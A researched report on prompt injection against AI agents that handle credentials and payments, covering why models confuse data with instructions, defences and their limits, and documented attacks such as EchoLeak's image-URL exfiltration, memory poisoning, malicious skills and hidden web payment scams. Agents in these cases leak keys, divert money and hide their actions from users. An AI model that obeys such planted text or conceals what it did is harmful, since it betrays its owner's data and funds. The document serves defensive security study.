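# Adversarial robustness of autonomous agents handling credentials and financial data

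## Why can text that an agent reads take control of it?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its output causes actions such as sending an email, editing a file or paying a bill. An agent is adversarially robust if it keeps doing its owner's work while somebody else tries to redirect it. This became important in practice when companies began to give agents passwords, access tokens and the means to pay, because the same agents read email and web pages that strangers write.

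The best-known attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. The attacker can succeed just by getting the agent to read this text, without first stealing a password or finding a bug in the program.

### The agent loop

Suppose the owner of a small firm has an assistant of this kind. It can read and send mail from her mailbox, use a tool to pay bills from the firm's bank account, and open a file of API keys, the strings of characters that programs use to prove to an online service that they are allowed to use it.

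Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her new mail and pay the electricity bill. Ordinary software around the model builds a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a description of the tools and her request. The model then produces text. If the text is formatted as a tool call, such as a request to list unread messages, the software carries out the call and adds the result to the end of the prompt. The model runs again on the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until the output is a final answer instead of another call.

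The model only produces text, and software acts on that text to use the mailbox or the bank. The software also adds whatever a tool returns, including the full text of every email, to the same prompt from which the model produces its next call.

Suppose one of the new emails comes from an attacker and tells the assistant to send the key file to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the attacker has succeeded through *indirect* prompt injection, in which the attacker's text arrives in content that the agent reads while working. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker types into the conversation, as anyone can with a shop's public chatbot. Direct injection is less of a risk for an assistant with a single owner, because she has no reason to attack her own assistant, though she may paste in a document without knowing what it contains.

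In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its maker's rules. He complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor, when their own users could lose data.

A credential is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, an API key, an access token, or the session cookie that keeps a browser logged in. The assistant holds several, and an attacker can harm its owner in three ways.

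- **A secret gets out.** The assistant mails the API keys to the attacker, who can then use them from any computer.
- **The assistant misuses a credential without revealing it.** OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case from the company's own testing of the agent in its Atlas browser. The user asked for an out-of-office reply. A planted email in the inbox led the agent to send the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. No password went anywhere.
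- **A payment changes.** The money goes to a different account, or the amount is wrong.

A forged electricity bill can direct a payment to an attacker's account without containing any instruction to the assistant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that an attacker's data can corrupt the arguments of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instruction. Strictly speaking, the forged bill is ordinary fraud and not prompt injection, but an agent that pays bills has to withstand both.

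### One sequence of tokens

One reason an agent may obey instructions in an email is that the software around the model joins all the parts of the prompt into one string. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p‖d), where the model F receives the task description p and the data d joined by plain concatenation. Nothing stops whoever wrote d from putting instructions in it.

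A tokeniser then splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a single table. So the token for "pay" gets the same vector in the owner's request and in the attacker's email.

Developers use special tokens to mark where their own instructions, the user's messages and the tool results begin and end. But the model processes these tokens in the same way as all the others. In the layers that follow, a mechanism called attention lets each position in the sequence draw on earlier positions, in proportions that depend on the content. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, write this step as a sum of a trusted part and an untrusted part. The model generates its next tool call from an internal state that combines both parts, and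 no separate component checks which part an instruction came from.

Training usually makes the model act on the owner's words rather than the email's. Developers train it to give the developer's instructions precedence over the user's, and the user's over anything a tool returns. This produces a strong tendency, stored in the same numerical weights as the model's grammar and its knowledge of geography. A parser, by contrast, is a program that sorts its input by fixed rules and rejects whatever breaks them.

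A report on agents by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, also traces the problem to the single stream of tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). The report maps prompt injection to six of the ten categories in OWASP's list of top risks for agentic applications.

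A model can mistake data for instructions even when there is no attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up a Microsoft Phi-3 model as an email client, told it never to act on requests in the emails, and asked it for a summary. One email was from a colleague called Daniel, who was planning a team event and innocently asked the person reading it for a quick reply to confirm receipt. The model sent the reply despite its instructions.

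### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Databases had a closely related problem, which programmers largely solved. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the firm's accounting program looks up a supplier by pasting a name from a web form into the text of a query. If somebody enters a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database executes it.

Parameterised queries prevent this. The program first sends the query with a blank where the name belongs, and the database parses the full structure of the command before the name is filled in. It then treats the name only as a value to search for. If an attacker enters a fragment of SQL, the database looks for a supplier with that exact name and finds no match. This works whatever the attacker types, so nobody has to recognise malicious names.

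In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) group prompt injection with SQL injection, buffer overflows (where oversized input spills into memory that controls the program) and cross-site scripting (where a web page runs code that a visitor typed into it). They argue that structural defenses succeeded where detection failed in the cases that programmers have solved, but they list no solution for prompt injection.

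Willison chose the name "prompt injection" because he saw the same underlying fault in SQL injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison has become dangerous because it leads experienced security staff to expect a similar fix. A database engine treats commands and values differently by design, so a fix can enforce the difference. A language model has no such built-in distinction because it only predicts the next token. Training it to give priority to instructions, or marking which part of the text is data, adds the distinction on top without changing how the underlying technology works.

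A large part of the problem is that English has no syntax that separates commands from data. In SQL, a parser can tell a command from a value by its position. But in English, "payment is due on Friday" is a fact to report if the agent's owner asked for a summary, and a reason to act if she asked the agent to keep up with the bills.

Even with better labels, an assistant would still often need to let untrusted text influence its actions. To pay its owner's electricity bill, for example, it has to take the amount and account number from an email. A database can treat a supplier's name purely as data because the command is complete before the name arrives, but the assistant often can't work out its next step until it has read the email. Preventing emails from affecting its behaviour at all would protect it from attacks by email, but would also make it fairly useless for handling email.

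### How well models learn the difference

No parser enforces the separation between instructions and data, so it depends on how well the model has learned it. Zverev and colleagues proposed measuring this with a probe, a short instruction whose one-word answer is unlikely to appear by accident. The probe is placed either among the instructions or in the data the model is given to work on. In one example, the task is to judge the tone of a sentence about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The model should answer "murder" if the probe is among the instructions, but if it is in the data, the model should judge the tone without answering the probe.

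Formally, for a model g, a task s, data d and a probe x, the separation score is

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x+d), g(s+x, d) ) ]

where D measures the distance between two distributions of possible outputs and E is the average over many examples. A model that simply glues its two inputs together scores zero, because moving the probe from one to the other changes nothing. Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, so Zverev and colleagues count instead. Of the cases where the model answers the probe as an instruction, they take the share in which it does not answer the same probe as data.

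On 9,160 examples, nine models scored between 13% and 73% without special measures. The more capable model in a family tended to score lower, perhaps because it can both do the task and answer the probe. GPT-4, for example, scored 21%, while GPT-3.5 scored 57%. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95%. Further training raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but the share of probes they answered when these were legitimate instructions fell from 68% to 50%.

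These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the study's caveats are still relevant. Zverev and colleagues say that experiments cannot prove separation impossible, and that GPT-4 may have scored well partly because it helped generate the test examples. The probes were also harmless questions that nobody had tuned to get a response. A model that ignores 95% of such questions might ignore far fewer instructions from an attacker who rewrites each one until it works.

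In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the reason in models' internal activity and found that how a text sounds can outweigh its role label (system, user, tool and so on). They trained a simple classifier to identify the label from this activity, using the same passages of ordinary web text under every label so that the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then applied it to text that sounded like a user's message but had the tool label, as a command hidden in an email would. In all four models they probed, the classifier gave "user" a probability of 76% to 88% and "tool" at most 20%.

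How strongly a command registers as user text in the model predicts whether the attack succeeds. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the wording of the command stayed the same while the framing around it varied. The success rate was 2% where the command registered least as user text and 70% where it registered most. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues reworded injected text to keep its argument but remove the style it had imitated, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is good evidence that the style itself helps cause attacks to succeed. However, the probing covered open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and it is not known whether the largest commercial models of late 2026 have the same confusion to the same degree.

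### A deputy with keys and money

Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that an attacker tricks into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. The assistant in the example can log in to the owner's mailbox and pay from her account, which the attacker cannot do directly. When the assistant acts on the attacker's text, the mail server receives a valid session and the bank receives a valid payment order, and neither has any sign that something is wrong.

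Programmers can usually fix a classical confused deputy, for instance by making it check who each request is made for. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", since the model determines whose request it is from the same tokens the attacker helped write. He advises designers to assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and to consider whether the system can tolerate that.

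Willison's "lethal trifecta" describes when this can lead to data theft. An agent is vulnerable if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and has a way to send information out. Besides sending an email, it can leak a secret through the address of a web page it fetches, an image that loads automatically or a link that the owner clicks. Getting private data to an attacker in these ways is called exfiltration.

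A mailbox alone meets all the conditions, because it contains private data, anyone can write to it, and it can send mail. Willison gives the example of an email that asks the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages and then delete them from the inbox. The attacker could then get into the owner's other accounts, because many services let whoever controls a mailbox choose a new password.

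The trifecta is a test for data theft, so passing it does not show that an agent is safe in general. An attacker can divert a payment through an agent that has no private data and no separate channel to the attacker, if the agent reads untrusted content and can make payments. Meta's "Rule of Two" lets an agent have at most two of the three properties unless a human approves its actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) reported that Ariel Fogel, a security researcher and OWASP contributor, called both ideas helpful for limiting damage but not a complete defence. Fogel also said that research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties present.

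Hijacking an agent that handles credentials or money does more harm than making a chatbot give a bad answer, which the reader can ignore. The owner can cancel a leaked API key, but she cannot undo what the attacker accessed before then. Nor can she take back a leaked tax return, and some payments cannot be reversed. The attacker also profits directly, without needing to find a buyer, so a failure rate that sounds low may still be too high. If an injection works once in a thousand tries and the attacker emails it to 100,000 assistants, on average a hundred owners lose money, and the other 99,900 emails cost the attacker next to nothing. Willison similarly criticizes products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, writing that 95% is a failing grade in web security.

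### Attackers and success rates

Claims that an agent resists attacks mean little without a threat model, which states what the attacker can see, control and try, and what the defender is protecting. Narisetty and colleagues describe the usual threat model for tool-using agents. The attacker knows how the system works, including its defences, and controls at least one source that the agent reads, but cannot alter the model's weights or the software that enforces the rules. The defender is protecting the agent's consequential actions and the private data it can access.

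Threat models can give attackers advantages they would not have in practice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which participants saw the whole conversation up to the point of injection and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. A stranger who emails a firm's assistant knows neither. But participants had only a single turn, so they could not follow up one injected message with another.

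The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, so it depends on how both are defined. Participants in that competition made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, a rate of 3.2%. But they could see the agent's response to each attack and submit only the promising ones for judging. They submitted 67,634, and the success rate among those was 12.8%. The definition of success was also strict. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action *and* show no sign of it in its final answer to the user, so an attack that moved money but left a clue in that answer would have counted as a failure despite the financial harm.

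An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence it faces. Testing a defence against a fixed list of old attacks measures only its resistance to those attacks. Narisetty and colleagues describe several defences that reportedly kept attack success rates near zero on fixed lists but failed badly once researchers could tailor attacks to them.

### Can training remove the weakness?

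The shared token sequence explains why an attack is possible, but not how often one succeeds. A learned distinction could fail half the time or once in ten million times, and the agent loop would have the same structure. That structure therefore supports Narisetty and colleagues' claim that defences inside the model give "no guarantee", but not the stronger claim that they always fail.

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that deterministic guarantees are "challenging". In the same post, it was optimistic about the practical risk. OpenAI had trained a second model to invent attacks on its browser agent, then trained the agent to ignore the ones that worked. Its stated aim was to keep making attacks harder. Whether that is enough depends on what the attacker stands to gain, and attackers have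 reason to put more effort into reaching a firm's bank account than most inboxes.

By mid-2026 there was reasonable evidence that such training works. In June, after about 6,000 emails had failed to extract a secret from a publicly advertised test assistant, Willison (2026), a longtime sceptic, wrote that the laboratories' efforts did appear to make attacks much harder. In July Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet". In August Anthropic published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's newest models in its coding tool, Claude Code.

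The 720 failures reflect both the models' training and a separate classifier model, because the tests ran in auto mode, where the classifier reviews each action before it happens. Willison asked for independent confirmation and doubted that auto mode could catch a malicious software package whose installation looked like a normal part of the job. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. It relied on a booby-trapped file, and Willison later agreed with a reader that it was not a classic prompt injection, because the agent never followed a malicious instruction. In June, despite what he granted about training, Willison still said he would not deploy a production system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

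The two camps mostly agree about the guarantee but disagree about what training teaches. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that recognises where text came from, and so ignores a command in an email however it is phrased, from one that has memorised what known attacks look like. Only recognition of the source would carry over to new attacks. They conclude firmly that the models memorise. Most of the models they tested resisted an ordinary injected command almost completely, but more than half of the attacks succeeded once the researchers added forged reasoning that imitated the model's own and justified obeying the same command. Those were 2025 models, and one such result can't settle the question for later ones, but it suggests checking how much the test attacks differed from the training attacks whenever a low success rate is reported. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding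 the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reported a similar finding in November: training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and a larger collection of attacks may contain only one attack repeated many times.

Pant and colleagues claim to have closed the question with a proof. They require that an agent's decisions about tools and permissions depend only on what untrusted text means, never on how it is encoded, so that a meaningless string of characters at the end of an email should change nothing. They then show that no mechanism inside a model of the current kind can guarantee this perfectly. One step concerns how well anything could tell trusted from untrusted text by its internal representation alone. With both equally likely, the smallest achievable error is

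error = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap at all. Any overlap leaves some error.

The formula is standard and correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than "impossible". With a TV of 0.998, the error is one in a thousand, and nothing in the argument stops training from pushing it lower. The overlap is obvious for the raw vectors of single words, but the proof only assumes it for the deeper representations that drive the tool calls. The argument is still useful because it shows which designs it does not cover: models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, models whose attention structurally bars untrusted text from the parts that decide on actions, and systems where software outside the model authorises actions.

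Two of those three would change the model itself, so a differently designed model might guarantee what training cannot. Zverev and colleagues also guessed that a real solution would benefit from new architectures. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists candidates such as typed regions of the prompt and attention that tracks where text came from, and notes that the difficulty is making such labels effective. Even a model with effective labels would still pay the forged electricity bill if nothing else checked the account number, because the bill contains no instruction for the model to ignore.

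## How are secrets stolen and payments diverted in practice?

Researchers have found several ways to steal secrets and divert payments through agents, but the evidence varies widely in strength. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers attack an agent they set up themselves. A flaw shown in a product is stronger evidence because the attack worked on software customers were using, though researchers normally test it on their own accounts. A payload found online is attack text that somebody put on a real website or in a real download, whether or not any agent obeyed it. Only a confirmed loss means that an owner lost data or money.

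### Data sent out in an image address

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Ravia (2025) explains how his team at Aim Labs built the attack in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Copilot answers an employee's question by searching her mailbox, files and chats and adding to its prompt whatever looks relevant. The attacker only had to send her an email, which then had to get through four stages.

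1. **The filter.** Microsoft used a classifier to catch prompt injections. The email never mentioned AI and addressed its instructions to the human recipient, so the classifier let it through.
2. **Retrieval.** Copilot reads an email only if it seems relevant to a question. The attackers repeated their instructions under many headings, such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, so that questions on any of these topics could bring the email in.
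3. **The address.** The instructions told Copilot to pick the most sensitive item in its context and add it to the address of an image on the attacker's server. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links in a less common notation.
4. **The fetch.** Browsers load images automatically, so the employee did not have to click. Microsoft's page accepted images only from a list of approved domains. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address given to it, and this service passed the request, secret included, to the attacker.

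In the email, the attacker also asked the reader never to mention it, so Copilot left it out of the answer. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the victim would have noticed at most a broken image.

Ravia calls this a zero-click attack, although the employee still had to ask Copilot something that brought the email into the prompt. The attacker could get only what was in the prompt at that moment, but that could include the chat history, files and Teams messages. Ravia says no setting available to customers would have prevented the attack.

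Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives two severity ratings for it, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft reported no known use against customers, so EchoLeak counts as a flaw demonstrated in a product.

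EchoLeak does not seem to have been the first prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in production, although Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case. Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that a researcher discovered a leak in the same Copilot in February 2024. In that attack, an email led the assistant to search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The user had to click the link, and EchoLeak's main advance was to remove that step.

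Microsoft could close the gaps in link removal and the list of domains with ordinary software fixes. The classifier is harder to fix, because an email that asks a colleague to collect some figures looks much like one that asks Copilot to do it.

Researchers found a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. An attacker could hide invisible instructions in an email, directing the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and again there was no evidence of victims. But the request came from the research service's servers rather than the user's browser, so the user's employer might have had no record of it.

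### Keys taken from coding agents

Programmers' agents are a more direct source of credentials, because the keys to databases and cloud services are often stored in files next to the code. In August 2025 Zenity, a company that sells security software for agents, showed that an outsider could reach those files through the code editor Cursor. Many firms automatically turn customers' support requests into tickets in Jira, a work-tracking program, so a customer can write text that a programmer's agent will later read. When a programmer asked Cursor to deal with a planted ticket, the agent searched for keys and sent them out. The ticket described what the keys look like without calling them keys, so the request seemed harmless.

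Zenity also planted instructions in a document that ChatGPT could open through a user's connected Google Drive. ChatGPT searched the drive for API keys and leaked them through an image URL, much as Copilot did in EchoLeak.

In April 2026, researchers at Johns Hopkins University showed that they could steal keys from coding agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub. One way to attack such an agent is through a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code that anyone can submit on most public projects. An agent that reviews pull requests automatically may have access to the project's keys and permission to post comments, so an attacker could get it to post the keys publicly. Blocking outside images would not prevent this, because posting comments is part of the agent's normal work.

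Zenity and the Johns Hopkins team showed flaws in products. They did not report thefts from customers.

### False entries in an agent's memory

Malicious text that an agent reads in one session can take effect in a later one, because many agents save notes or past conversations and add the relevant ones to later prompts. In 2025, researchers at Princeton University exploited this in ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that handle cryptocurrency.

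The attacker sends an ElizaOS agent a message that imitates a record of earlier instructions to send transfers to the attacker's address. ElizaOS saves the message in its memory. When someone else later requests a legitimate transfer, the software retrieves the false record along with the request, and the agent sends the money to the attacker's address.

This was a laboratory demonstration, but the method would suit an attacker who wants to divert recurring payments. If the small firm's assistant stored a false note that the electricity company had changed its bank account, it could send the payment to the attacker every month. The owner could read the whole conversation in which she requested the payment and find nothing suspicious, because the attacker's message arrived weeks earlier.

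### Malicious add-ons

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that trade and pay, uses OpenClaw as its example of a design in which the model directly controls a wallet's private keys or has authority to sign for the wallet. Users can extend OpenClaw with skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with programs, that teach the agent a new task.

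Anyone could publish a skill on OpenClaw's public registry, and in February 2026 the company Koi Security reported several hundred malicious ones there. Many posed as useful tools, and their instructions called for a "prerequisite" that was really a program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Unlike most of the text that researchers find on web pages, these skills delivered working malware. It is unclear how many people lost anything, because a download doesn't show that the malware ran or found a wallet.

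Software registries had malicious packages long before agents existed, but a malicious skill can attack through plain-language instructions alone, with no malicious code for a scanner to find. Training a model to distrust emails and web pages is also less useful against skills, because the owner installed the skill so that the agent would follow it.

### False news and dishonest counterparties

False news, like the forged electricity bill, can cost an agent's owner money without containing any instruction. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three language models a position in a stock and showed them one fake headline. All three sold their whole position, and they did the same when shown the fake press release that cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000.

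People fell for the Emulex hoax too, but agents add a danger because many may run on the same few models and read the same news. Wang and Saxena simulated a market with 400 agents that made the same decisions as the models had, and one fake headline caused a crash in every run. In 300 runs, the trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never started. An attacker who had bet on a fall would profit without access to anyone's account.

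This is a laboratory demonstration, and the crash depends on the strong assumption that each agent sells its whole position in a single order and all the orders arrive within one decision cycle. Real agents with different owners, models and timing would probably act less uniformly. The finding about design is stronger. Of 15 published academic schemes for trading agents, none described both checking where a piece of news came from and confirming it with another source.

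Other attacks use text that agents must read to do their work. A cryptocurrency token's creator chooses its name, so an agent that lists a wallet's tokens reads words that a stranger wrote. An agent that negotiates a purchase also has to read the seller's messages.

Mao and colleagues point to a subtler target, the evaluator agent in the Agent Commerce Protocol, a scheme that lets agents hire one another. The protocol holds the buyer's money in escrow until the evaluator judges whether the work meets the agreed terms. A seller who manipulates the evaluator could get paid for bad work, even if the buyer's agent resists every injection.

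Much of this is still inference. Mao and colleagues derived 12 ways a failure in one part of such a system could harm another, partly by asking, for pairs of components, whether an attack on one could bypass the other's defences. They call three of the 12 more speculative because fewer works directly support them.

### Payloads on the live web

Attack text on public web pages is easier to count than attacks by email, and several teams have looked for it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported its results in March 2026. Google published its results in April, as did the security company Forcepoint, in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) describes a large academic search.

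| Search | Method | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Repeated scans of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion pages; known phrases, then a Gemini model, then human review | No totals; malicious category up 32% from November 2025 to February 2026 |
| Sewani | Forcepoint's monitoring of public sites, using phrases such as a command to ignore earlier instructions | 10 payloads |
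| Unit 42 | Detections in Palo Alto Networks' own monitoring data | 12 cases described; 22 attack techniques; 6.2% of detections sought unauthorised transactions |
| Khodayari and colleagues | About half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot; 3,963 phrases, then a partly manual check | 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts |

Khodayari and colleagues scanned 24.8 million hosts and found injections on about one in 87,000. Very few look like attempts at theft. Site owners placed about 81% of the injections on their own sites, often to protect their content or expose automated visitors, and the most common template was a request for random numbers. Google likewise found mostly pranks, search-engine tricks and attempts to keep AI agents away. It saw only a few attempts to steal data, and the one example it gives was a site author's experiment. It did not find significant use of the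 advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

A few payloads are written to make an agent send money. The most striking one contains a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and the steps to confirm the payment, all hidden from visitors to the page. Sewani and Unit 42 both describe it on the same site, so their reports should not count as two independent discoveries, though Unit 42 also found it on another site. Sewani takes the level of detail as a sign that the payload is a weapon ready for immediate use. He may be right about the intention, but neither report shows that an agent ever paid.

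Unit 42 found other pages that tried to make agents buy a subscription, donate through the payment company Stripe or order running shoes. It rates severity by what the attacker wanted because it has little data on which attacks succeed, so a payload can be rated "high" or "critical" even if it never fooled an agent. Its percentages also call for some caution, since the text and charts disagree on some shares and it gives no total for converting them into page counts.

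Sewani's collection includes one demand for a secret API key. The same text contains an instruction to the assistant not to reveal "the flag", the usual word for the hidden string that players look for in a hacking puzzle. The text may have been a trap for people who use AI to solve puzzles rather than a serious attempt to steal keys.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from about July 2026, describes the most convincing example of a payment scam. A website posed as documentation for a programming library and used keywords chosen to make it appear in searches. Hidden text and metadata presented a $3 developer licence as the way to clear an error message. An agent trying to fix its owner's code could easily treat the payment as a step in the task. The site accepted cards or about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, and its code generated a fake API key for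 anyone who paid in ether.

Zscaler tied the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories linking to similar sites, including the running-shoe site in Unit 42's report. This looks more like an organised business than a prank, but the overlap also means the two companies were partly describing the same operation.

Zscaler tested whether the scam could work by building an agent with a payment tool, no spending limit and instructions to operate independently, a set-up designed to show the greatest possible exposure. It ran the agent with 26 models, using no real money. The agent paid when running on four of them: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

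Zscaler also found a fake version of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text instructing models to rank it as the genuine site. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake as genuine when given it alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when given it alone. No model accepted it when Zscaler also supplied the official site. Giving an agent the correct address before it logs in or pays may therefore help more than improving its ability to spot suspicious pages.

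Khodayari and colleagues measured how often models follow injections already on the web. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the rate peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. The task was to summarise a page, so the trials provide little evidence about payments, but they suggest that most injections now on the web are weak.

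Crude attacks are also the easiest to find. Google, Forcepoint and Khodayari and colleagues all began by searching for well-known phrases. The EchoLeak email avoided any mention of AI and read like a note to a colleague, so such a search could easily have missed it. It would also have been in a private mailbox, which no web archive covers. The counts are useful evidence about crude attacks on public pages, but a skilled attacker targeting a particular firm has little reason to leave the attack where a crawler can find it.

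### Why confirmed losses are hard to count

None of these cases includes an identified owner whose hijacked agent lost a traceable sum. The closest is the payment scam that Zscaler described, whose cryptocurrency wallet had received money. But the payments were larger than the scam's price, and Zscaler suggests that the attacker may have used the wallet for earlier schemes.

Unsupported claims of losses can still spread. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, says that the two Zscaler campaigns resulted in "financial losses", but Zscaler's own post documents none. A tally based on such entries would count a sandbox test and a suspicious wallet as a loss.

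The true number could still be well above the publicly known number. A firm may have no record of a leak like ShadowLeak's. A thief can also use a stolen API key months later from another computer, when nobody connects it with an email that an assistant summarised. Some owners won't notice a $3 charge, and not all who do will investigate it.

The companies that run the assistants often have the best evidence, and outsiders can't easily check it. Microsoft's statement that nobody used EchoLeak against its customers deserves some weight because Microsoft ran the servers, but the company also had an interest in reporting no attacks. To trace a loss to an injection, an investigator would need a log of everything the agent read, including old memory entries and installed skills, and of every tool call that followed. An investigator with only the bank statement may be unable to tell a hijacked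 agent from a forged bill or an owner's mistake.

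## How well do trained models and filters hold against attackers who adapt?

Companies that sell agents mostly try to stop prompt injection by training the model to ignore instructions in emails and web pages, marking untrusted text in the prompt, or having a second model screen incoming text. These defences block most known attacks, but many published defences failed badly against researchers who kept adjusting their attacks. The newest commercial models seem considerably harder to break this way, though nobody has shown that any of them resists every attack.

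### Four defences and their costs

The most direct defence is to train the model on injections. Each training example contains a user's request, data with an injection in it, and the answer the model should give if it ignores the injection. According to SecurityWeek, Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on realistic scenarios with injections that an automated attacker had generated to target sensitive information. Google built the attacker partly because searching for weaknesses by hand was too slow (Google DeepMind, 2025).

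This training has side effects. The models in Zverev and colleagues' study became much better at ignoring commands in data, but they also answered fewer legitimate ones. Training can also move the weakness elsewhere. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool results and found that early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes in. The owner of the small firm might paste in a supplier's letter, for example.

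An instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer over the user and the user over tool results, is a broader form of the same idea. Developers train the model on conflicts between the levels and reward it for obeying the higher one, so in principle it can resist attacks it hasn't seen before. But people often want an agent to follow instructions in tool results. If a user tells her assistant to do what her accountant asks in an email, the assistant has to follow some of the email's instructions and still refuse anything she wouldn't have wanted. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of a hierarchy on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, in which existing attacks scored 0.68 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 without any adaptation.

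Marking untrusted text requires no model training. The software puts special markers in the prompt to separate trusted from untrusted text and defines them in a standing instruction. Microsoft uses a version called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to remind the model of it. Both methods require little more than some extra tokens, but they rely on the model to act on the markers or the reminder.

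A classifier is a separate model, often a small one, that labels text as safe or suspicious. Developers can use it to check what goes into or comes out of the agent's model without changing that model. A real supplier who has changed banks and a fraudster who wants the next payment may send almost the same email, so a classifier strict enough to stop the fraudster will also raise false alarms that hold up the supplier. A classifier that is too lenient will miss attacks like the EchoLeak email.

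### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

Researchers often measure these defences on AgentDojo, a public benchmark from 2024. It simulates an agent using tools in four settings: banking, the chat service Slack, travel booking and an office workspace. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. In the banking setting, for example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill, while the attacker has planted text in the bill's file to get money sent to their own account. A program then checks the simulated account to see whether the attacker's goal was met. Damianakis and Psounis used a version with 949 such pairs.

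Checking the account is a sound way to score the result because it doesn't rely on the agent's own report. AgentDojo's weakness is its attack text, which testers produce by inserting each goal into one of a few hand-written templates that stay the same from year to year. Developers can adjust a defence until it stops these templates without learning much about how well it stops other attacks.

In January 2025, new attacks raised the hijacking rate in tests by the US standards agency NIST from 11% to 81%. Google also tested Gemini 2.0 with adaptive attacks, and SecurityWeek reports that they succeeded more often than the earlier attacks in 16 of 24 cases. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes one of the company's automated attackers, which sees only the text that the target produces, as an ordinary customer would.

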